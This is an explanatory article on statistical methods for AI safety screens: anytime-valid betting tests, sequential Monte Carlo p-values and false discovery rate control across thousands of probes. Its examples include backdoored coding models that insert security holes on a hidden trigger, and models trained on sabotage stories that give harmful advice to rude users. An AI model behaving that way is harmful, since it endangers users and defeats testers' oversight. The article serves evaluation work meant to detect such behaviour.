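# Stopping safety evaluations early while controlling false discoveries

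## What are safety probes, and why is it costly to run thousands?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangers before release, and often again afterwards. Much of this testing consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, whether it encourages users to harm themselves, or whether some odd string of characters makes it misbehave. A safety probe is one such question, usually whether the model shows a given behaviour more often than a stated rate. Testers answer it by running the model repeatedly. Each execution and its grading make up one run. A run counts as a hit if the grader (a person, a program or another AI model) records the behaviour.

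A developer may have thousands of probes, and each needs many runs. Stopping a probe as soon as its result looks clear would save money, but doing this naively produces false alarms. Testing thousands of probes at once also produces false alarms.

One probe for a dangerous capability is the Zero Energy test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The test is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. A run counts as a hit if the model takes over the network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title, with their cyber safeguards off, took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

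*Story Imprinting* (2026) contains a probe for an unwanted behaviour, giving harmful advice after the user has been rude. An auditor model talked with the target model about matters such as insulin doses and a circuit breaker that kept tripping, and a judge model scored each transcript. A score of 8 or more counts as a hit here. Models trained on 100 stories of sabotage produced hits in 9.1% of conversations, and models trained on 2,000 produced them in 27.5%. The model without this extra training had a hit rate close to zero. The researchers chose the cut-off, and their main results used a score of 5, which can only add hits.

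A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that stays dormant until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. The tester usually does not know what the trigger is. Suppose a tester suspects that a coding model inserts a security hole whenever the prompt contains a certain string. Each run gives the model a programming task with the string in it, and a hit is a run whose code has the hole. The tester compares the hit rate with the rate for harmless strings of similar length, because a model that writes insecure code anyway would produce hits with any string. Each candidate string is a separate probe, so a tester with ten thousand candidates has ten thousand probes to run.

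Behavioural testing also involves large numbers. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of a method used by the AI company Anthropic, reports 2,300 test conversations per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 dimensions. If each pairing of a scenario with a dimension counted as a separate probe, there would be about 34,500 probes with two runs each. Two runs per scenario may be enough to estimate an average over all the scenarios, but they give very little information about any single one.

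### Why one run does not settle a probe

A language model generates each piece of its output partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different results. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same output, but in practice the output can differ because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests vary.

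Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical passes, using 60,000 runs of coding agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) on 500 real software problems. An agent's score on the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten identical passes, and the variation persisted at temperature 0. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agents then pursued different solutions.

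For a safety probe, the results on individual tasks matter more than the overall score. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. On about 37% of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the result of a single run would have depended on luck. Results also vary between runs on longer office tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores to differences between repeated runs of the same set-up.

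Rare behaviours are even harder to detect. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs and the runs are independent, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If it misbehaves in 1% of runs, the tester needs 299.

### What the runs cost

The best public accounts of cost come from tests of agents' usefulness, which involve similar work to safety tests. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on coding, web, science and customer-service tasks for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 a run at September 2025 token prices. Costs vary widely around that average. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the site of the AI company Hugging Face, puts one agent's pass through all of GAIA, a test of web search and reasoning, at up to $2,829 on a frontier model. The article calls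 that pass a "run", but it covers many runs in the sense used above. The article also estimates that running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can cost far more per run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts one long run on a simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) uses AISI's figures to report results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest such network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

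The table multiplies these prices by 100,000, which is what 1,000 probes would need at 100 runs each.

| Kind of run | Cost of one run | Cost of 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $119,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, average | $1.84 | $184,000 |
| Simulated network, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $8.5 million |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | $16.8 million |

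The bottom row is an extreme case, since nobody is likely to build a thousand networks as elaborate as Zero Energy. A large developer could afford the screens in the upper rows for one model, but less easily if it repeated them for every new version.

Makers of ordinary benchmarks often save money by testing on a sample of the questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on this practice. A sample can give a good estimate of an overall score, but each safety probe is a separate question that goes unanswered if the tester skips it. The obvious remaining way to save money is to run each probe fewer times.

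### One probe as a statistical test

A developer uses a probe with a threshold of 1% to test whether the model misbehaves in more than one run in a hundred. The null hypothesis is that there is nothing of concern, which here means a hit rate of at most 1%. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses null hypotheses of the same form. One example is that a model's summaries of a famous novel exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time.

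The tester does 100 runs and counts the hits. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least that many hits if the rate is exactly 1%, the least favourable case under the null hypothesis.

| Hits in 100 runs | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.003 |

By convention, testers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which for this probe means four or more hits. Rejecting the null hypothesis is called flagging the probe. A p-value of 0.018 means that a model right at the threshold would produce four or more hits in 1.8% of such tests, not that the model has a 1.8% chance of being harmless.

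A false positive, or false flag, is a flag on a probe whose null hypothesis is true. The 5% rule caps the probability of flagging such a probe at 5%. Here the probability is at most 1.8%, because hits come in whole numbers and three are not quite enough for a flag, so a flag takes at least four.

Power is the chance that the test flags a probe with a real problem, and it depends on how often the problem occurs. With 100 runs and a threshold of four hits, the power is 99% if the true hit rate is 10%, 74% if it is 5%, and only 14% if it is 2%. An unflagged probe may therefore still have a real problem. More runs raise the power, but they also cost more.

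### Checking after every run

A tester who pays for each run will want to check the results as they arrive and stop early if there are already many hits. But an ordinary p-value assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance.

Checking the 1% probe after every run raises the chance of a false flag. If the first run is a hit, the p-value is 0.01, the probability of a hit in one run at a 1% rate, so the tester flags the probe immediately. One hit anywhere in the first five runs is also enough, as are two within the first 35 or three within the first 82. Each of these rules alone keeps false flags under 5%, but a tester who keeps checking applies all of them, and a harmless model is flagged if it meets any one. A model with a hit rate of exactly 1% has about an 11% chance of being falsely flagged somewhere in the first 100 runs, compared with 1.8% if the tester looks only once,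 at the end. With repeated checks, that chance keeps rising as the runs continue.

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies comparing two groups that had no real difference between them. The simulated researcher checked the results up to 100 times, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, and 37.6% of the studies produced false positives. Ordinary p-values offer no protection against this kind of repeated checking, which statisticians designed anytime-valid p-values to handle.

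### A thousand probes at once

Even a tester who never peeks will get many false flags when running many probes. If 1,000 probes are all harmless and each has a 5% chance of a false flag, about 50 will be flagged. The 100-run test above would flag fewer, but still about 18 if all the models' hit rates were exactly at the threshold.

The share of flags that are false depends on how many probes have real problems. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 probes have a true hit rate of 5% and the other 950 are harmless, with true hit rates at the threshold. The test flags about 37 of the real problems and about 17 of the harmless probes, so roughly a third of the flags are false. With only 10 real problems, the same test flags about seven of them and about 18 harmless probes, so roughly seven in ten flags are false.

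One response is to limit the chance of even one false flag in the entire screen. The simplest method that guarantees a chance below 5% across 1,000 probes allows each probe a false-flag probability of only 0.00005. In the 100-run test, this raises the number of hits needed for a flag from four to eight and reduces the power to detect a true rate of 5% from 74% to 13%, so the developer would miss most of the problems.

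The false discovery rate (FDR) is a looser standard. It is the fraction of a screen's flags that are false, averaged over many hypothetical repetitions of the screen. The fraction counts as zero when there are no flags. If a developer holds the FDR at 10% and the screen produces 40 flags, about four false ones would be unsurprising, though any particular screen can do worse than the average. When every probe is harmless, every flag is false, so the fraction is one whenever anything is flagged and the FDR equals the chance of at least one false flag. The two standards therefore differ only when there are real problems to find. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the usual way to hold the FDR below a chosen level.

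Without such control, the FDR can be very high. Madras and colleagues measured FDRs of roughly 0.4 to 0.95 for existing methods in which one AI model searches for behaviour patterns in another.

A developer can tolerate some false flags if a flag only leads to a closer look, as it usually does. In a small example of this, *AuditBench* (2026) ran 106 scenarios three times on each model, used a judge model to score the roughly 318 transcripts, and gave an investigating agent access to the 50 that scored as most concerning or bizarre. A false flag at that stage wastes some of the investigator's time, while a missed danger may remain in the released model, so it makes sense to accept a few false flags in order to miss fewer dangers.

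The closer look can also fail to settle the question. In its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that a version of the model scored within the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. It classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people as targets. If the score alone had been enough to block a release, a false flag would have had far more serious consequences, and an FDR of 10% would be harder to defend.

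## How can a p-value stay valid when runs stop early?

Anytime-valid methods let a tester check the results after every run by measuring evidence as a gambler's money in a fair game. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each run. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy or stopping rule makes money on average. So if the wealth grows twentyfold, either the tester has been very lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

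### A fair bet against the null hypothesis

Before seeing each run's result, the tester sets two factors, one that multiplies the wealth if the run is a hit and one that multiplies it if the run is a miss. Neither factor can be negative, so the wealth never falls below zero. Their average, weighted by the chances of a hit and a miss under the null hypothesis, can be at most 1. The tester may change the factors between runs based on earlier results. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe the general form of this game, which also works for many other kinds of data.

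The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false flag. For α = 0.05, the wealth has to reach 20.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. It implies that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however many runs there are.

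To see why, suppose the tester leaves the game as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and otherwise plays to the end. Leaving early is equivalent to choosing factors of 1 from then on, which the rules permit, so the average final wealth is still at most 1. If the wealth reached 20 in more than one game in twenty, those games alone would raise the average above 1, since wealth in the other games is never negative. So the wealth can reach 20 in at most one game in twenty. The argument is the same for a hundred runs or a million.

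An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The tester's wealth after 50 runs is an e-value. An e-process is a measure of evidence, updated after each run, that is an e-value whenever the tester stops, as long as the decision to stop doesn't use future runs. The tester's wealth, updated after each run, is an e-process. An anytime-valid p-value is also updated after each run, and it keeps its error guarantee whenever and for whatever reason testing stops. Testers usually calculate it by dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far. By Ville's inequality, this p-value has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.05 if the null hypothesis is true.

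If the wealth climbs to 16 and then drops to 4, the e-value is 4, but the p-value stays at 1/16, or about 0.06, because it depends on the highest wealth reached. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, think such p-values may exaggerate the evidence, and compare them to judging a company by the most it was ever worth. The highest wealth is still a valid basis for flagging, since Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching the flagging threshold.

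A run can stop for non-statistical reasons. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) points out that the guarantee holds even if the money runs out or the stopping rule is unknown. A developer can therefore end a probe early because of a release date and still report a valid p-value.

### The 1% probe as a bet

The probe in the previous section had a threshold null, the hypothesis that the hit rate is at most a stated number, in that case 1%. Suppose the tester suspects that the true rate is 10%. A hit is ten times as likely at a 10% rate as at a 1% rate (0.10/0.01), and a miss is 0.909 times as likely (0.90/0.99). The likelihood-ratio bet uses these two ratios as its factors. It is fair at a hit rate of exactly 1%, because the average factor is then 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1. At any lower rate the average factor is below 1, so the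 bet is valid for the whole null hypothesis.

If the suspicion is correct, no other bet makes the logarithm of wealth grow faster on average. Statisticians maximise the logarithm because wealth multiplies from run to run, and maximising average wealth would favour bets that usually end in ruin.

Here is a short sequence of runs that ends in a flag at α = 0.05.

| Runs | Result | Wealth afterwards | Anytime-valid p-value |
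|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Five misses | 0.62 | 1 |
| 6 | Hit | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| 7–10 | Four misses | 4.2 | 0.16 |
| 11 | Hit | 42.4 | 0.024 |

The wealth passes 20 at run 11, and the tester can stop there. If the tester had planned exactly 11 runs, the ordinary p-value for two hits would have been 0.005. The anytime-valid p-value is almost five times as large because it has to allow for the other moments when the tester could have stopped.

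With this bet, the tester flags a model after two hits within the first 18 runs, three within 44, four within 69 or five within 94. A model with a hit rate of exactly 1% has about a 2.2% chance of being falsely flagged in the first 100 runs under this rule, compared with about 11% if the tester keeps checking an ordinary p-value. Under the betting rule, the chance stays below 5% however long the tester continues.

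The runs don't have to be independent for the guarantee to hold, but when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a hit on the next run, given everything that happened on earlier runs, must never be above 1%.

### Betting when the true hit rate is unknown

The tester rarely knows what hit rate to suspect, and a bad guess can make the test miss a model it should flag. If the true rate is 10%, the bet above reaches 20 after about 27 runs on average. If the true rate is 2%, the null hypothesis is still false, but hits are too rare to make up for the misses, and the wealth tends towards zero, as it does for any true rate below about 4%. A tester who suspected 2% would use factors of 2 and 0.99 and would eventually flag the model, but only after more than 750 runs on average.

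One solution is for the tester to estimate the hit rate before each run, using the earlier runs, and bet as if the estimate were true. Suppose the estimate is the number of hits plus 1, divided by the number of runs plus 10. It starts at 10%, so the first bet is the same as before. After 20 straight misses it has dropped to 3.3%, so a hit would multiply the wealth by only 3.3 and a miss would reduce it by 2.4%. After 90 straight misses the estimate is down to 1%, and the tester stops betting until a hit raises it again. The bets are valid even when the estimates are poor, because each estimate uses only past runs.

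The added 1 and 10 prevent ruin. If the tester used the plain share of hits, a hit on the first run would make the estimate 100%. The next bet would put everything on another hit, and a single miss would reduce the wealth to zero for good. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, smooth their running estimates similarly.

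Another solution is to divide the initial wealth among several bets. The tester could put half on a rate of 10% and half on 2%, and let each half grow or shrink separately. The total is still an e-process if the tester chooses the shares before seeing any data, because an average of fair games is fair. The total is always at least half of what the better bet would have earned alone, so at worst that bet has to reach 40 instead of 20. This takes about five extra runs if the true rate is 10%, and nearly 180 if it is 2%.

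All these bets have the same form. If X is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the factor is 1 + λ(X − 0.01), where the tester chooses λ between 0 (no bet) and 100 (everything on a hit). The likelihood-ratio bet for a 10% rate has λ = 9.09. The formula also works if the grader gives scores between 0 and 1 and the null hypothesis is about the average score. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) proves that every fair betting game that tests a stated value of such an average takes this form, so the tester only has to choose how λ changes from run to run.

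### Ranking a candidate against controls

Some probes, such as the backdoor example, have no natural threshold. Their null hypothesis, called a comparison null, is that the candidate (here the suspicious string) behaves like a set of harmless controls.

The tester computes a statistic Y0 for the candidate, such as the number of hits in ten runs, and the same statistic for control draws Y1, Y2 and so on. Each draw may require several runs. Larger values are more suspicious. If the null hypothesis is true, the values are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint distribution. A later section discusses what could serve as controls for a language model.

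A control at least as extreme as the candidate counts as a loss, because it is evidence against the tester's suspicion. With B draws and L losses, the classical Monte Carlo p-value is (1 + L)/(B + 1), so 99 draws with two losses give 0.03. This p-value is valid because a candidate that is exchangeable with the controls is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, and therefore has a 3% chance of being in the top three of 100.

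With B control draws, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), even if the candidate beats every control. A p-value of 0.05 needs at least 19 draws, and one of 0.0001 needs at least 9,999. A tester who runs many tests at once may need levels that low. The tester also has to choose B in advance, so even a candidate that is obviously ordinary after 20 draws requires all B.

The statisticians Besag and Clifford devised a test that stops early for ordinary candidates. The tester chooses a number of losses, h, and draws controls until the h-th loss. If the h-th loss comes at draw n, the p-value is h/n. With h = 10 and the tenth loss at draw 25, the tester stops with a p-value of 0.4, which is too high for the candidate to be of interest.

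The p-value is valid for the same reason as the classical one. With h = 10, it is 0.05 or less only if the tenth loss comes at draw 200 or later. For that to happen, the candidate must rank in the top ten of 200 values (itself and the first 199 controls), which has a 5% chance under the null hypothesis. But a very unusual candidate may lose only once in hundreds of draws, so the rule saves no draws on the candidates the tester most wants to find.

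Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, removed this limitation. Suppose the tester wants to stop after t draws with L losses, where L is less than h. The worst that could still happen is that every later draw is a loss. The h-th loss would then come at draw t + h − L, and Besag and Clifford's p-value would be

h/(t + h − L).

The tester can report this number immediately. It is never smaller than the p-value the tester would have got by waiting for the h-th loss, so reporting it cannot add false flags.

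With h = 10 and no losses, the p-value is 10/100 = 0.10 after 90 draws, 10/200 = 0.05 after 190, and 10/1,000 = 0.01 after 990. Each loss along the way means the p-value takes one more draw to reach these values. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* (Fischer, Barry and Ramdas, 2024) shows this delay, also using h = 10. The p-value stops changing once the tenth loss occurs.

With a smaller h, the test needs fewer draws but depends more on luck. With h = 1, a candidate reaches 0.05 after only 19 draws without a loss, but if it loses once before then, it can no longer reach 0.05. A candidate that 1% of controls would match or beat has a 17% chance of failing at the 0.05 level with h = 1. With h = 10, it is very unlikely to fail, but the test takes about 192 draws.

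This test is also a betting game. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that draw t is a loss is (1 + L)/(t + 1), where L is now the number of losses before that draw. The chance is 1/2 for the first draw, and 1/11 for the tenth if there have been no losses. A tester who always bets everything on the candidate winning multiplies their wealth by 2, then 3/2, then 4/3 with successive wins, and has 20 after 19 wins. This strategy gives the same p-values as h = 1. For larger h, Fischer and Ramdas derive the formula from more cautious bets.

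### The binomial mixture strategy

Fischer and Ramdas also propose a strategy that adapts to how difficult the decision is. Let q be the share of losses that the tester would see after an unlimited number of draws. This is the p-value that the classical formula would approach as B grew. Under the null hypothesis, q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The binomial mixture strategy spreads its initial wealth evenly over all values of q between 0 and some number c. After t draws with L losses, its wealth is

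P(more than L successes in t + 1 trials)/c,

where each trial succeeds with probability c.

As the draws continue, the wealth approaches 1/c if q is below c and 0 if q is above it. In effect, the tester has bought a ticket for 1 that pays 1/c if q is below c. The price is fair because, under the null hypothesis, q is below c with probability c.

The tester has to choose c smaller than α, because the wealth can never exceed 1/c and must reach 1/α to flag a candidate. With α = 0.05 and c = 0.04, the wealth can approach 25, and a candidate without losses passes 20 after 39 draws. With c = 0.049, the maximum is about 20.4, and the same candidate needs 77 draws. But the larger c guarantees that the tester will eventually flag any candidate with q below 0.049, while c = 0.04 guarantees this only for q below 0.04.

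The anytime-valid Besag-Clifford test with h = 10 needs 190 draws to reach this level for a candidate without losses, so the mixture is much quicker here. But the mixture's p-value cannot fall below c, even with more draws, while the Besag-Clifford p-value can fall to 0.01 and lower. This matters if the tester does not know in advance what level a probe must meet.

Fischer and Ramdas reanalysed a medical trial in which 18 of 32 treated patients and 5 of 21 controls had successful outcomes. They repeated the test 1,000 times with fresh random draws. The binomial mixture rejected the null hypothesis every time, with a mean of 147 draws and a median of 97. The original Besag-Clifford method with h = 10 used 200 draws and failed to reject three times. In their simulations, the mixture had slightly less power than the Besag-Clifford method at α = 0.05. The gap was larger at α = 0.01, where the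 limit of 1,000 draws often ended a test while the wealth was still promising.

### What the flexibility costs

At the same number of runs, an anytime-valid test of this kind usually has less power than a test with a sample size fixed in advance, because the wealth has to reach 20 to protect the tester at every stopping point, while a fixed test needs protection at only one. Ramdas and Wang give the example of testing whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. With 280 flips fixed in advance, the best test at the 5% level rejects fairness at 154 heads. The likelihood ratio is then only about 0.96, so a betting tester would have slightly less than the initial wealth after the same flips.

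How much power a betting test loses depends on how well the tester bets. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, compare tests on 100 normally distributed observations whose true mean is 0.3 standard deviations above the null value. The fixed test has 91% power. A likelihood-ratio bet has 79% power if it uses the true mean, and 47% if the mean has to be estimated from the data. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a similar gap, with 90% power for a fixed test and 44% for a betting test. They say that betting tests often need a maximum sample nearly twice as large to match the fixed test's power.

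The betting tester often stops long before the maximum, which lowers the average sample size. In the coin example, a tester who rejects fairness at a wealth of 20 and gives up at 0.05 needs about 139 flips on average if the coin is biased and 138 if it is fair. This is about half of the 280 flips in the fixed test, with power of 0.96 against 0.95. However, an unlucky sequence can last much longer than 280 flips, so this tester needs a flexible budget. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports a similar tradeoff. Its anytime-valid test has power of 0.73 if judged only at the 2,676th observation, against 0.95 for the fixed test, but it uses fewer observations on average when it can stop early.

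Koning and van Meer describe a way to avoid the loss of power. The tester chooses a fixed test and, after each observation, calculates the probability under the null hypothesis that this test will end in a rejection. Tracking that probability gives an anytime-valid test that agrees exactly with the fixed one at the planned end. For example, the 100-run probe from the previous section flags a model with four or more hits, so the outcome is certain at the fourth hit and the tester can stop there without losing any power. Holmes and Walker stop somewhat sooner, when a rejection is very likely, and adjust the test slightly to compensate. In their examples, this typically saves 20–25% of the observations when the null hypothesis is false, but makes the maximum sample about 2% larger.

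The table compares three ways of running the 1% probe for at most 100 runs. The betting test is the one with a suspected rate of 10%.

| | All 100 runs, flag at four hits | Stop at the fourth hit | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags at a 1% hit rate | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Power at a 5% hit rate | 74% | 74% | 62% |
| Power at a 10% hit rate | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Average runs at a 10% hit rate | 100 | 40 | 26 |

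The betting test is quickest when the problem is as common as the tester suspected, but it misses more of the rarer problems. On a harmless model, all three tests nearly always last until run 100 or close to it.

To save runs on harmless models, the tester needs a futility stop, which ends a probe's runs when the probe is unlikely ever to be flagged. Stopping this way cannot create a false flag, so the tester can do it at any time, and the only risk is missing a real problem. Fischer and Ramdas stop for futility when the wealth falls below α. The wealth would then have to grow more than 400-fold to reach 20, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 400 under the null hypothesis. In the 1% probe, 32 straight misses at the start trigger this stop. A model with a 10% hit rate has a 3% chance of starting that way, and one with a 5% rate has a 19% chance.

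If a tester knows the significance level and will never need more than 100 runs, stopping at the fourth hit is hard to improve on for rarer problems. But this rule commits the tester to one level and one maximum number of runs. If the probe later has to meet a level of 0.001, four hits in 100 runs are not enough, and the guarantee does not cover extra runs. The betting tester can continue until the wealth reaches 1,000, which takes about 55 runs on average if the true hit rate is 10%.

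## How is the false discovery rate controlled when probes stop at different times?

An anytime-valid p-value remains valid when a tester stops a single probe early. In a screen of many probes, the tester also has to decide how low a p-value must be to flag a probe. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), this threshold depends on the results of all the other probes, some of which may still be running.

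### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Suppose a tester has M probes and wants an FDR of at most α. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/M. The tester then flags the k probes with the smallest p-values. Here is an example with ten probes and α = 10%.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit kα/M | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
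| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | No |

The third p-value is above its own limit, but its probe still gets a flag because the fifth p-value is within its limit. The procedure has the same effect as testing all ten probes at a level of 0.05. Guarding against even one false flag would have required a level of 0.01 for every probe, and only one probe would have received a flag.

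At that level, ten harmless probes would produce at most half a false flag on average, which is 10% of the five flags. This is not a proof, because the tester chose the level after seeing the p-values. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2021) restates the classical theorem that, if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a particular way, the FDR is at most α times the share of probes that are harmless.

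### Updating the flags after every round

Fischer and colleagues apply BH repeatedly while the screen is running. They wrote their algorithm for tests that rank a candidate against control draws, but its steps also work for threshold probes, with runs in place of draws. Each round has four steps:

1. Make one more draw for every active probe and update its p-value.
2. Apply BH to the current p-values of all M probes, using the last p-value of any probe that has stopped.
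3. Flag the active probes that pass, and stop them.
4. Stop the active probes that look futile.

The screen ends when no probe is active.

The tester never has to withdraw a flag. An anytime-valid p-value reflects the strongest evidence so far, so it never rises. BH is monotone, so lowering any p-value can add flags but cannot remove them. A developer can therefore start investigating a flagged probe while the rest of the screen continues.

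Fischer and colleagues give an example with 1,000 probes, α = 10% and the anytime-valid Besag-Clifford p-value with h = 10. If no probe has any losses, every p-value is 0.10 at draw 90, and the tester can flag all of them. If only 100 probes have no losses, their p-values reach 0.01 at draw 990. This equals the BH limit for 100 flags, so the tester can flag all 100. Every other probe is settled by draw 999, because by then it has either had ten losses or been flagged too.

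With a fixed number of draws, the tester would have to plan for a single flag. That flag needs a p-value of 0.0001, so every probe would need at least 9,999 draws. In the sequential screen, the number of draws depends on the share of probes with strong evidence. A million probes, 10% of them without losses, would also need fewer than 1,000 draws each. But if only 1% of the probes have strong evidence, the limit falls to 0.001 and those probes need 9,990 draws.

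The binomial mixture strategy needs an extra step because the tester must choose c to suit the level of the test, which BH does not fix in advance. Fischer and colleagues imagine a separate bettor for every possible level. The bettor for level a uses c = 0.9a, for example, and wins when its wealth reaches 1/a. The p-value is the lowest level at which a bettor has won so far. In practice, the tester only has to check the bettor at the level BH currently requires. A candidate without losses passes the 0.01 level after 254 draws this way, compared with 990 for the Besag-Clifford p-value.

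The two strategies also differ in when the flags arrive. With Besag-Clifford p-values, no probe gets a flag until one particular draw, when all the probes still active get flags together. In a simulated screen by Fischer and colleagues, all 304 flags came at draw 328, so a tester who ran out of money at draw 300 would have had none. The binomial mixture had produced more than half of its 305 flags by draw 147, though the slowest flags took far longer.

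### Which stopping rules have a proof

BH does not control the false discovery rate under every kind of dependence between p-values. The usual condition is positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, a low p-value on a harmless probe must not make high p-values on other probes more likely. The exact definition applies to any set of possible results in which raising the p-values of one result always gives another result in the set. The probability that the results are in such a set, given that a harmless probe's p-value is at most x, must never fall as x rises.

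Independent p-values satisfy PRDS, as do p-values from one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics with no negative correlations. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that a single negative correlation violates PRDS in one-sided tests, and any correlation at all violates it in two-sided tests. A grader that assigns each transcript to exactly one category of harm would create negative correlations, because a hit on one probe is then a miss on the others.

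The table shows what Fischer and colleagues established for their algorithm. In every row, the tester can also stop a probe as soon as it is flagged.

| Procedure | Futility stop | Dependence between probes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | Any rule | Any | Proof |
| BH | Limits on losses fixed in advance | Independent | Proof |
| BH with Besag-Clifford p-values | At the h-th loss | PRDS | Proof |
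| BH with the binomial mixture | When wealth is too low | PRDS | Argument and simulation |

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is BH with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 probes. It controls the FDR under any dependence among the p-values. It also works with any stopping rule, because an anytime-valid p-value stays valid even if the tester uses the results of other probes to decide when to stop. However, it requires many more draws. In the example with 100 loss-free probes, the tester would need nearly 7,500 draws per probe instead of 990.

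Stopping a probe once BH flags it does not change the FDR. The probe's p-value can only fall in later rounds and the BH limit can only rise, so a probe that passes now would also pass at every later round. The final list of flags is therefore the same as if the tester had kept the probe running. This holds even though stopping creates a form of negative dependence, in which lower p-values on other probes let a probe stop sooner and so keep a higher p-value.

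Futility stops need more care because they can remove true flags, which raises the share of false ones among those that remain. They cannot add flags, because they leave a p-value higher than it might have become. If the probes are independent and each probe's futility rule uses only its own results, the stopped p-values are also independent, which makes it simple to prove that the false discovery rate is controlled.

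For dependent probes, the proof relies on the fact that whether the Besag-Clifford p-value ends at or below a given level depends only on the number of losses in a fixed number of draws. With h = 10, for example, it ends at 0.05 or less if the candidate has fewer than ten losses in the first 199 draws, and not otherwise. For other strategies, the p-value depends on the whole sequence of wins and losses, which can violate PRDS. Suppose a candidate passes a strict level if it wins the first draw, and a looser level if it either wins the first draw or loses once and then wins twice. Let q be the share of losses after unlimited draws, as before. A harmless candidate that passes the strict level has a 1% chance of having q above 0.9, while one that passes the looser level has only a 0.91% chance. PRDS requires the chance at the looser level to be at least as high as at the strict level.

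Fischer and colleagues expect this effect to be too small to matter. In simulations of 1,000 screens at each of six correlations between probes, ranging from 0 to 0.9, the FDR stayed below its target with the binomial mixture. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the simulations only covered screens in which every pair of probes had the same nonnegative correlation.

Their futility rule for the mixture is also not covered by their proof for independent probes, because it uses the other probes' results. The rule calculates the highest level at which BH could still test a probe if every active probe were flagged. With 1,000 probes, 50 flags and 300 probes still active, that level is 10% × 350/1,000 = 0.035. The tester stops a probe when the wealth of its bettor at this level falls below 0.035.

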